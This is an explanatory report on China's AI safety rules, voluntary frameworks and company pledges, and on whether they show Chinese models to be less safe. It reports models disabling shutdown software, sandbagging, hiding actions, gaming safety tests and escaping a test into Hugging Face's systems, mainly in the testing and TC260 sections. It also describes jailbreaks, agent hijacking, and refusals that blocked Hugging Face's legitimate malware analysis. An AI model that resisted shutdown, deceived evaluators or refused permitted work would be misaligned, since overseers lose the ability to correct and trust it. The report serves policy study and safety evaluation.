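# China's AI safety rules and company commitments as evidence on whether Chinese models are less safe

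## What is the safety gap, and what could rules and promises show about it?

The safety gap is the claimed difference in safety between leading Chinese and American AI models, and between the companies that make them. The Chinese models come mainly from DeepSeek, Alibaba (the Qwen series), Z.ai (GLM) and Moonshot AI (Kimi). These companies release many of their best models as open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, run them on their own hardware and modify them. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their strongest models private and sell access to the models.

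Critics of Chinese models cite their behaviour. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the risks were growing as the models became more capable, and that the models' behaviour and security could differ in ways that ordinary evaluations might miss. Defenders cite Chinese law, which they call stricter than American law, and the safety commitments that Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Researchers at DeepSeek and Alibaba have endorsed China's regulatory framework and described it as misunderstood, according to a November 2025 press report listed in *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

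Test results can't be compared directly with laws or pledges, because a test records what a model did with particular prompts, while a law or pledge records what a company must do or has said it will do. Several conditions must hold before anyone can infer from a law or pledge how the model behaves.

### Who writes the rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) polices internet content and is the country's lead AI regulator. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes China's AI security standards. Under CAC guidance, it also writes the AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026. The industry ministry guides the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which organised the December 2024 commitments. The ministry also oversees the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that announced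 those commitments and tests models.

The documents these bodies issue differ greatly in how strongly they bind companies. A company that breaks a binding CAC rule risks a penalty. A standard sets out how to build or test something, and it is binding only where a law or regulator requires companies to follow it. A voluntary pledge influences companies through their reputation, if at all. The TC260 framework and the AIIA commitments are both voluntary.

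Translation adds a further difficulty because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A document on AI *anquan* may therefore be about leaked data, forbidden political content, hacking, or an AI system that escapes human direction. Concordia AI's English summary of one CAICT publication uses "safety" for the report and "security" for the model tests inside it. The ambiguity matters because the argument over the safety gap is mostly about frontier risks, which are severe harms from the most capable models. These risks are that a model helps with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or that people lose control of an AI system, so that it acts outside human direction and they cannot readily stop it. CAICT observed that foreign evaluations focus more on frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

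### What recent tests found

Two groups tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June 2026, and their results seem to conflict. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave the model tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (work that could serve medicine or weapons), and it refused none of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* relays these results from TechCrunch and doesn't give the number of tasks. By contrast, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious hacking requests it received.

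The wording of the requests probably explains much of the difference. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the evaluators wrote 30 requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. They sent the requests unaltered, then again with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals). GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times. The evaluators also gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to turn a known flaw in a vulnerable copy of Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. These tasks asked for an exploit without stating a malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 never refused, in runs of up to 300 turns.

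GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than the other Chinese models. It did better against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that the model reads while working for someone else. None of the publicly available attacks CAISI tried succeeded. Under automated red-teaming, in which software keeps generating new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. CAISI is part of a government that competes with China, but it reported the favourable findings along with the rest.

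Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed on 16 July, and CAISI tested its hacking ability with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 never reached arbitrary code execution, the stage at which an attacker can run any program on the target, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Another test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts.

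Kimi K3 was therefore less capable at hacking, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations at any point that UK AISI and CAISI describe. Although a less capable model can do less harm when misused, safety rules do not deserve credit for a lag in capability, and that lag shrinks with each release.

Chinese evaluators have found weak safeguards too. In November 2025 CAICT published its tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". According to Concordia AI's summary, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks and resisted requests to rewrite code for malicious ends only 53.7% of the time. CAICT is under a Chinese ministry,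 so it has little motive to exaggerate these results. But it tested no American models, so the results don't show whether American coding models would have done any better.

The same limit applies to Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor, which tracks models from 15 developers in four areas: cyber offence, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes the first round, in which the highest risk score that any model had reached rose over a year by 31% for cyber offence and 38% for biological risk. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Its 12 August update, the first after the platform's relaunch in July, reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These trends are a reason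 to worry about frontier models, but they cover the whole field and don't by themselves show a difference between Chinese and American developers.

### What the tests leave unclear

Most of these comparisons set an open-weight Chinese model against a closed American one, so the models differ in release policy as well as nationality. In CAISI's evaluation, for example, the evaluators downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own servers with no added filters, because that is how someone who downloads it would encounter it. They tested the American models through commercial services with the developers' filters on. CAISI cautioned that testing GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service might give different results.

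Those filters are a large part of a closed developer's safeguards. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that monitoring, automatic classifiers and bans on abusive users all require control over access. A developer loses that control when it publishes the weights. The remaining protection comes mostly from training the model to refuse, and users can remove that too. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) raised this concern about GLM-5.2. An American open-weight model would have the same weakness, so an evaluator trying to isolate the effect of nationality would have to compare open models with open ones and closed models with closed ones.

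Comparisons among closed American models suggest that a model's safety depends a good deal on which company made it. The research group FAR.AI attacked four of them under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300, whereas the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Newer models still differ. On Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single jailbreak attempt has a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Gemini 4 Neon.

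Critics can fairly reply that publishing a model's weights is itself a decision about safety, and that Chinese companies do it more often with their best models. An attack does the same harm whether the cause was the developer's country or its release policy. But this reply changes the critics' claim, because it attributes the safety gap largely to openness. A rule would then have to cover open releases to narrow the gap.

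The capability tests are biased in the opposite direction, because UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full capabilities. An ordinary customer could therefore not get the 76.2% result on ExploitBench.

Refusals are only one part of safety, and they can block legitimate work. When an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test in the summer of 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face first asked commercial American models to analyse the malicious code. They refused, so it turned to GLM-5.2. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, who argues that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what permissions an agent has and whether it runs in an isolated environment.

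Loss of control needs a different kind of test. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group with roots at Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, a figure that fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise the test, so it might behave differently in ordinary use (AsiaOne, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, 2026). This problem is growing for every evaluator. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing that they were being tested to noticing nearly as often as American models.

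### When a rule or a promise counts as evidence

Rules and commitments might help answer the questions that tests leave open. A rule or commitment can do so only if it covers the risk in question, applies to the release in question, is enforced or kept, and changes what the model does.

Whether a rule covers a given risk is the easiest thing to check, since it mostly takes reading the rule. Chinese law requires tests of what a public chatbot says, but a model could pass them all and still write a working exploit, so a strict rule about one risk is poor evidence about another. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, reads the Chinese rules as aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic cyber or biological misuse.

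A rule can also address the right risk but fail to contain it once a model's weights are public. Z.ai can filter requests on its own website, and a regulator can require it to do so, but neither can control a copy of the weights on a server in Texas. Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 through tiered access and acknowledged that once the weights were public, it could not control how people changed or used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

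Companies in either country may fail to keep their safety promises. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that leading American companies had weakened or voided earlier pledges. Anyone who had taken those pledges as proof of safer models would have had to revise that judgement, even though the models themselves may not have changed.

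The effect on the model is the hardest to establish. Kimi K3 had safeguards, but they did not prevent exploit development in the government tests. Even when a model improves, it can be hard to attribute the improvement to a rule. Fangcun found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved better than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. A regulator, a pledge or DeepSeek's own engineers might have caused this, and the scores would be the same in each case. A change in behaviour when the rule was introduced, largest in the models it covered, would be stronger evidence that the rule was responsible.

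The reverse inference, from a missing document to a missing practice, needs just as much care. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in December 2025, and none was Chinese. Such a policy, also known as a frontier safety framework, sets out how a company will measure frontier risks and what it will do when a model reaches a dangerous level. Z.ai published none for GLM-5.2. Yet GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests and resisted hijacking better than its open-weight rivals, which suggests that somebody at Z.ai had worked on both. (Some of the refusals may be second-hand. The security firm Graphistry has suggested that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of American models, in which case habits of refusal could have come along with the skills.)

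Companies also do safety work before they disclose it. Z.ai disclosed more about how it assesses risk for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) than it had for the previous edition, and a reader of the earlier edition could have taken the lack of disclosure for inaction. Nondisclosure justifies lower confidence in a company's safety work, because outsiders cannot check a threshold they have never seen or notice when the company drops it, but it does not show that the work doesn't exist.

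## What does Chinese law require of a model, and which models does it reach?

China regulates generative AI mainly as a service that companies offer to the public. The central rule is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in July 2023. It places duties on providers, meaning the organisations and individuals that offer such a service through a website, an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to a model.

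Under Article 2, the Measures cover anyone who uses generative AI "to provide services to the public" in mainland China, if those services generate text, images, audio, video or other content. They do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that "research, develop, and use generative AI technology", as long as they "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". The law firm Han Kun (2023) read Article 2 as excluding research and internal use.

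A lab can therefore train a model with dangerous capabilities and use it in-house without having any duty under the Measures. The OpenAI model that got into Hugging Face's systems was still experimental, and the Measures would not have covered a Chinese model at the same stage, though China's criminal law would still have applied.

### What a provider must do

To offer a Qwen chatbot to people in China, Alibaba must train it on data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and use personal information only with consent or on another legal ground. The chatbot's output must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not incite subversion or separatism, harm the nation's image, promote terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spread obscenity or false information. Alibaba must also take measures against discrimination and respect privacy, reputation and trade secrets.

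Once the chatbot is running, Alibaba is legally responsible for its output as a producer of online content. If the company finds illegal content, it must stop and remove that content, correct the model and report to the authorities. If it finds someone using the chatbot for illegal activities, it must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report.

The Article 14 duty to act against illegal users is the part of the Interim Measures that comes closest to addressing frontier risks. It applies only once a provider discovers misuse, such as a customer building malware for an attack. The Measures set no standard for how hard the provider must look for misuse or how reliably the model must refuse.

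Article 17 also requires services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator. An earlier draft would have required the assessment for every service offered to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final wording is narrower but vague. More than 1,200 services have now completed the filing, which suggests that regulators read it broadly.

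### How the tests work

TC260 first set out the details of the assessment in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003, under which companies should test a service when they file it and submit the results. A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but its stated purpose is to support filing, so a company that ignores it puts its filing at risk.

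Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, promotion of terrorism, obscenity, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
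| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, personal information, defamation, harm to physical or mental health | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful content in medicine, finance or critical infrastructure | 20 |

A company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The minimums in the table account for 1,130 of them, including 850 on core socialist values or discrimination. The company also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. Those it should answer cover subjects including China's political system, history, culture and heroic martyrs, so a model can't pass by refusing everything sensitive.

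Under the national standard, testers ask the Qwen chatbot 1,000 questions from the main bank and read its answers. At least 900 answers (90%) must contain none of the 31 risks. A second check, which uses keywords or classifiers on another 1,000 questions, has the same pass mark. The chatbot must also refuse at least 285 (95%) of 300 questions that it should refuse, and it may refuse at most 15 (5%) of 300 that it should answer.

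The training data must pass a separate test. Testers manually check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass. Software then checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. A developer such as Alibaba must also reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

None of the 31 categories names weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. An examiner could fit some dangerous answers into a broader category, for example by counting a working exploit as content that the law prohibits, but this would barely change the score. If 20 of the 2,000 questions asked for exploits, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. The model could write all ten exploits and still score 99% if its other answers were acceptable.

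TC260's 2024 document addresses frontier risks in one sentence, which states that providers should be cautious about AI that may deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and should focus on its possible use to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The document includes no test for these risks, and the drafters left the sentence out of the national standard. The standard does require companies to check models for backdoors and monitor inputs for injection attacks. These measures help protect models from attackers and are relevant to the agent hijacking that CAISI tested, but they don't address the use of models to carry out attacks.

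The tests can still affect a model's weights. The 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before any filtering, so a company has a reason to train acceptable answers into the model. The effects of that training remain in any copy it later publishes. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that Chinese models already carry some political discipline in their released weights. The rules therefore probably change how downloaded models handle political content, but they don't give companies a similar reason to train models to handle questions about exploits or pathogens safely.

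Companies have considerable control over the process. Under TC260-003, a provider could carry out the assessment itself if its legal representative and the responsible managers signed the report. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the national standard. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the Standardization Administration of China text, wrote in a note that it was unclear how enforceable the stricter measures were, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

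### Labels on generated content

The Interim Measures already required providers to label generated images and video. Since September 2025, a set of labelling measures and the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025, which specifies the method, have extended that duty. Providers must put a visible or audible label on content that could mislead people, such as a synthetic voice or a realistic scene. They must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated and names the provider. Platforms that distribute content must check for the hidden label and tell viewers when a post is, or appears to be, AI-generated.

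The labeling rules address deception, such as voice-cloning fraud or fake news photographs. They do little to reduce frontier risks, since an exploit works just as well with a label. They also rely on the service that generates the content to apply the labels, so someone who runs a downloaded model can leave them off.

### One Qwen model, released three ways

A provider's legal duties depend heavily on how it releases a model. According to Webster, Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, but went back to publishing the weights of its "Max" models with Qwen 3.8.

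When Alibaba offers Qwen 3.8 Max as a chatbot in China, it must meet all the duties above: the content rules, the assessment and filing, the labels, and the handling of complaints and illegal use. An API counts as a service too, but lawyers can disagree about whether the Measures cover one that Alibaba sells only to businesses. Han Kun reads the Measures as excluding a customer's internal use. Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key takeaways from China's finalized generative artificial intelligence measures* (2023) warns that the Measures don't define "the public", so a broad reading could make the exemption for companies and researchers less clear.

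Most of these duties apply only to services, so they don't cover Alibaba when it posts the weights for download. According to AI Safety in China, a group of Chinese legal experts wrote in *Science* in 2025 that the country's rules exempt both research and the open-sourcing of models. The group included the lead drafters of two proposed AI laws, along with employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek. The two companies benefit from that reading, though their staff are also well placed to know how regulators apply the rules. Article 2 doesn't mention open-source release. The exemption is inferred from the view that publishing a file is not providing a service, and a regulator could decide otherwise without any change to the text.

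The duties apply again when somebody in China builds a public service on the weights. A start-up in Shanghai that runs Qwen as a chatbot becomes a provider and is responsible for the chatbot's output. If its app only calls a model that another company has already filed, it can register with the CAC's local office instead of filing. TC260-003 also required companies that built on someone else's model to choose a filed one, but the national standard has no such clause.

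Access from abroad mostly falls outside the Measures. Article 2 covers services offered to the public in mainland China, so by its wording a service that Alibaba offers only to foreign customers needs no filing. An American company that runs Qwen for American customers has no duties under the Measures either. If that company also served people in China, Article 20 would allow the CAC to call for technical measures against it, which could include blocking. The Measures have no equivalent provision for Chinese models used abroad.

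The Measures therefore did not govern the downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 that CAISI tested. The model readily wrote exploits in those tests, but Z.ai could still have met every requirement for its chatbot in China.

Beijing could change this. Webster argues that the government can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Mark Witzke, a researcher of US-China technology policy quoted in a July report on open-weight models (Shen 2026), thought China might eventually judge such models too dangerous to release. The experts in *Science* also recommended more caution with frontier models because of the "extreme risks" of misuse. Webster points out that officials could require safeguards in training instead of banning open releases, and believes they have not yet decided how to balance openness and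 control.

### How far regulators enforce the rules

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and another 955 apps or features had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of new filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). These totals include 133 filings and 224 registrations from September and October. Each app must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number.

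Regulators also act against services that don't comply. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against unfiled models, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), the official account of the campaign's first phase, reports that by early July officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products and more than 26,000 accounts. They had also removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information and nine open-source datasets. Nine is a small number, but the removals show that the regulator can act against open-source material too.

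The same account says companies tightened their controls. Huawei's app store began checking filings and labels. Z.ai built models to review conversations in which the user's intent changes midway, and MiniMax blocked people who tried to write viruses or phishing software. So at least some Chinese services police cyber misuse on their own platforms, even though it isn't listed in the filing tests.

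It is harder to tell how severe the penalties are, because Xinhua gives no breakdown by offence and mentions no fines. The Interim Measures set no fines of their own and refer to the penalties in other laws. Where those laws specify no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the problem, and in serious cases suspend the service. The campaign's second phase targets false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors and paid manipulation of online opinion.

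### What has changed since 2025

The amended Cybersecurity Law of October 2025 has an article on AI that commits the state to supporting AI research and improving ethics guidelines and risk monitoring. The article creates no new binding duties for developers, as AI Safety in China explains.

The rules on human-like companions have had a more visible effect. In force since 15 July 2026, they cover services that offer continuous emotional interaction. They forbid virtual partners for minors and require providers to intervene when, for example, a user is thinking of suicide. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reported that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen had announced they would close their personalised agents on the day the rules took effect. Doubao attributed this to a product adjustment, and one analyst thought weak commercial prospects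 had played a part. But two competitors closing similar features on that same day is fairly good evidence that Chinese regulation can change products quickly, in this case to address emotional dependence and risk to children.

Ethics-review measures from April 2026 apply to earlier stages of development than the Interim Measures do, so research is no longer entirely unregulated. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees that review AI projects before they proceed, and outside experts must also review some high-risk projects. Whether the committees will examine frontier risks depends largely on supporting standards that CAICT and another state institute planned to write.

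For AI agents, the new documents are mostly standards and pledges. A national standard from June gives agents digital identities so that they can connect with one another (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). In November, CAICT and companies including Alibaba and Huawei launched a self-regulatory convention on agents (*Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact*, 2026). The courts may put more pressure on developers. Under an opinion from the Supreme People's Court, a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it is at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers should take more care as their systems become more autonomous (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*).

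By early December 2026, China had adopted no general AI law and no binding test for frontier risks. Those risks appear mainly in TC260's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260's emergency-response guidelines of September 2025 list an AI sharing hacking techniques as an example of a security incident, but they don't mention loss of control. Three groups of legal scholars have drafted model AI laws, while two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against passing an AI law yet. In July, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported that China intended to speed up AI legislation. On 6 November, the national legislature's standing committee voted on new laws covering subjects such as cross-border corruption and Antarctica. Its only vote specifically on AI ratified an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's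 *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

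## What do the voluntary framework and the company commitments ask, and have companies kept to them?

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers frontier risks that the binding rules mostly leave out. The committee first published it in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. Companies don't have to follow it, so it is mainly evidence of what Chinese officials and their advisers consider dangerous and which standards may come next.

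### Three versions of the framework

Even the first version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (v1.0, 2024) warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and could help attackers design cyber weapons. It advised developers to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data and to get better at tracing how people use AI systems. It treated loss of control as a future risk, in which an AI system might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans.

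The voluntary framework says little about open-weight models, except that flaws in a foundation model carry over to models built on it. It also proposes registering AI systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity, a threshold that China's filing system doesn't have, but gives no figure.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. Lin (2025) reported in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* that companies helped to draft it, and the acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. TC260 warned that criminals could more easily train "malicious models" from open ones, and that defects in open models could spread as developers built on them. Sheehan and Singer found its proposed remedy, a more careful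 assessment of how flaws spread, unsatisfying. Such an assessment would not stop someone from downloading a sound model and training away its refusals.

TC260 added the worry that terrorists could learn about weapons from AI systems that look up documents before answering. It also advised that, to address loss of control, people should keep the final decision at critical stages and systems should have circuit breakers for extreme situations. Version 2.0 introduced a scale of five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the level depends on where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it.

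TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now treats loss of control as a present concern as well as a future one. TC260 released this version on 14 September 2026, having written it with several expert bodies, including the CAC's data and technology support centre (Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)). One of its five principles is that AI must always remain under human control, and it calls for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to achieve this. It singles out agents that behave uncontrollably as a prominent risk. The preface also warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development might outpace people's ability to predict and control it.

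A box in the official text describes behaviour that the industry has already reported. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after a user told them to shut down. Others recognised a test and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Others broke out of a test environment to raise their scores and got into real outside systems. This last example matches the incident in which an OpenAI model got into Hugging Face's systems, though TC260 names no company. TC260 concluded that such behaviour makes models harder to interrupt and safety test results harder to trust.

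The drafters also compared the weaknesses of closed and open models. Outsiders can't easily audit a closed model's safeguards. Users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and the developer can't send a fix to every copy. A presenter on state television said that version 3.0 also specifies prohibited conduct for people who download and use open-source models, according to a transcript in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). But a voluntary document can't by itself bind anyone, especially users abroad.

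TC260 gives agents the most new attention. It lists ways they can go wrong, such as misusing their permissions, misunderstanding a task, calling a tool an attacker has tampered with, or relying on corrupted memory. It also warns that an agent might launch a cyberattack without being told to, in order to finish a legitimate task. One appendix contains a nine-page framework for managing the risks of agents.

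Another appendix covers risk grading, which still depends on the setting, the level of intelligence and the scale of use. Under the framework, companies should then match their safeguards to the grade. This works better for a hospital's diagnostic system than for an open-weight model such as GLM, because Z.ai can't know before it publishes the weights where or how widely people will use them.

### How advice becomes a standard

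Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), describes version 3.0 as a benchmark that regulators may use even though it isn't mandatory. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that the annual updates have let the CAC keep its influence over AI without issuing new binding laws.

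The framework has sometimes led to standards quickly. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of the listed standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by the following autumn. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks.

Progress on frontier risks has been slower. The national standard that companies use for their filings has no test for them. According to Concordia AI, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in November 2025 because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that in February 2026 CAICT nevertheless added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its own safety benchmark. TC260 has also set up a working group on AI safety and published a 90-page report on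 agents. *AI Safety in China* found that this report dealt mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools.

Political interest has also grown. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping made his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI. The specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* thought it was unclear whether he was using the term as AI safety researchers do. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* judged that Chinese leaders had put AI safety on the agenda but had not settled their views on it.

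Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said that China urgently needed routine professional testing of models' safety guardrails, and checks for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components (CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)). The centre helped write version 3.0 of the framework, so the remark is good evidence that nobody yet checks systematically whether companies follow the framework's advice on safeguards.

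### What the companies promised

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contain six promises. A company that signs them agrees to:

1. Put a named leader and a specialist team in charge of AI safety, and manage risks throughout a model's development and use.
2. Have red-teaming experts test models before each release or update.
3. Protect training data and users' data.
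4. Secure the hardware and software that its AI runs on.
5. Tell the public about its safety measures and about each model's abilities, limits and risks.
6. Research the safety of new applications, such as agents and robots, and share the findings.

Seventeen companies signed at first. They included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Z.ai (under its earlier name, Zhipu), MiniMax and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. DeepSeek also signed, but the English copy mistranslates its legal name as "DeepQuest". The others were 01.AI, 360, 4Paradigm, Ant, China Mobile, China Telecom's AI unit, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime. Moonshot AI isn't on the list, so these commitments are not evidence about the safety of its model Kimi K3.

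Seven months earlier, 16 companies had agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), and only Zhipu was Chinese. The two sets of promises overlap on testing and transparency but differ on what a company must do when a model is dangerous.

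| Subject | AIIA commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-teaming before release or update, with priority for reasoning, reliability and fields such as healthcare, finance and law | Internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats |
| Risk thresholds | "Realistic safety risk baselines", with no stated consequence for crossing them | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples |
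| Response to excessive risk | Processes to identify and reduce risks | No development or deployment if safeguards can't keep the risk below the threshold |
| Open models | "Appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" | No separate promise |
| Disclosure | Safety measures, abilities, limits and risks | Similar information, plus a published safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 |

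Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, and some of the wording is identical. He notes that only the Seoul commitments centre on red lines, while the Chinese ones are more thorough on data and infrastructure. He suggests they differ because Beijing wants AI to support economic growth and may regard red lines as too restrictive.

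The missing red lines matter a lot for frontier risks. For example, DeepSeek could test a model, find that it gave useful help with a biological weapon, disclose the risk in general terms and publish the weights anyway. Whether this broke the AIIA commitments would depend on what counts as an "appropriate" safety measure. By contrast, companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised not to release a model if they judged its risk intolerable and couldn't reduce it.

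The AIIA commitments could still influence later regulation. Singer notes that an AIIA pledge from 2019 and 2020, along with recommendations from AIIA working groups, laid the foundation for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

### Have the Chinese companies kept their promises?

In March 2025, CAICT began collecting examples of how companies were carrying out the commitments. Four months later, CAICT and AIIA launched a website with short summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the summaries as relatively generic, with little detail about individual companies. An outsider therefore can't use them to find out whether Alibaba red-teamed a particular Qwen model, what the testers found or whether Alibaba changed anything as a result.

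The organisers also updated the text that July. They broadened the sixth commitment to include assessing the risks of abuse in "high-risk scenarios", without defining those risks, and added a seventh on international dialogue. Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE joined the original 17 signatories.

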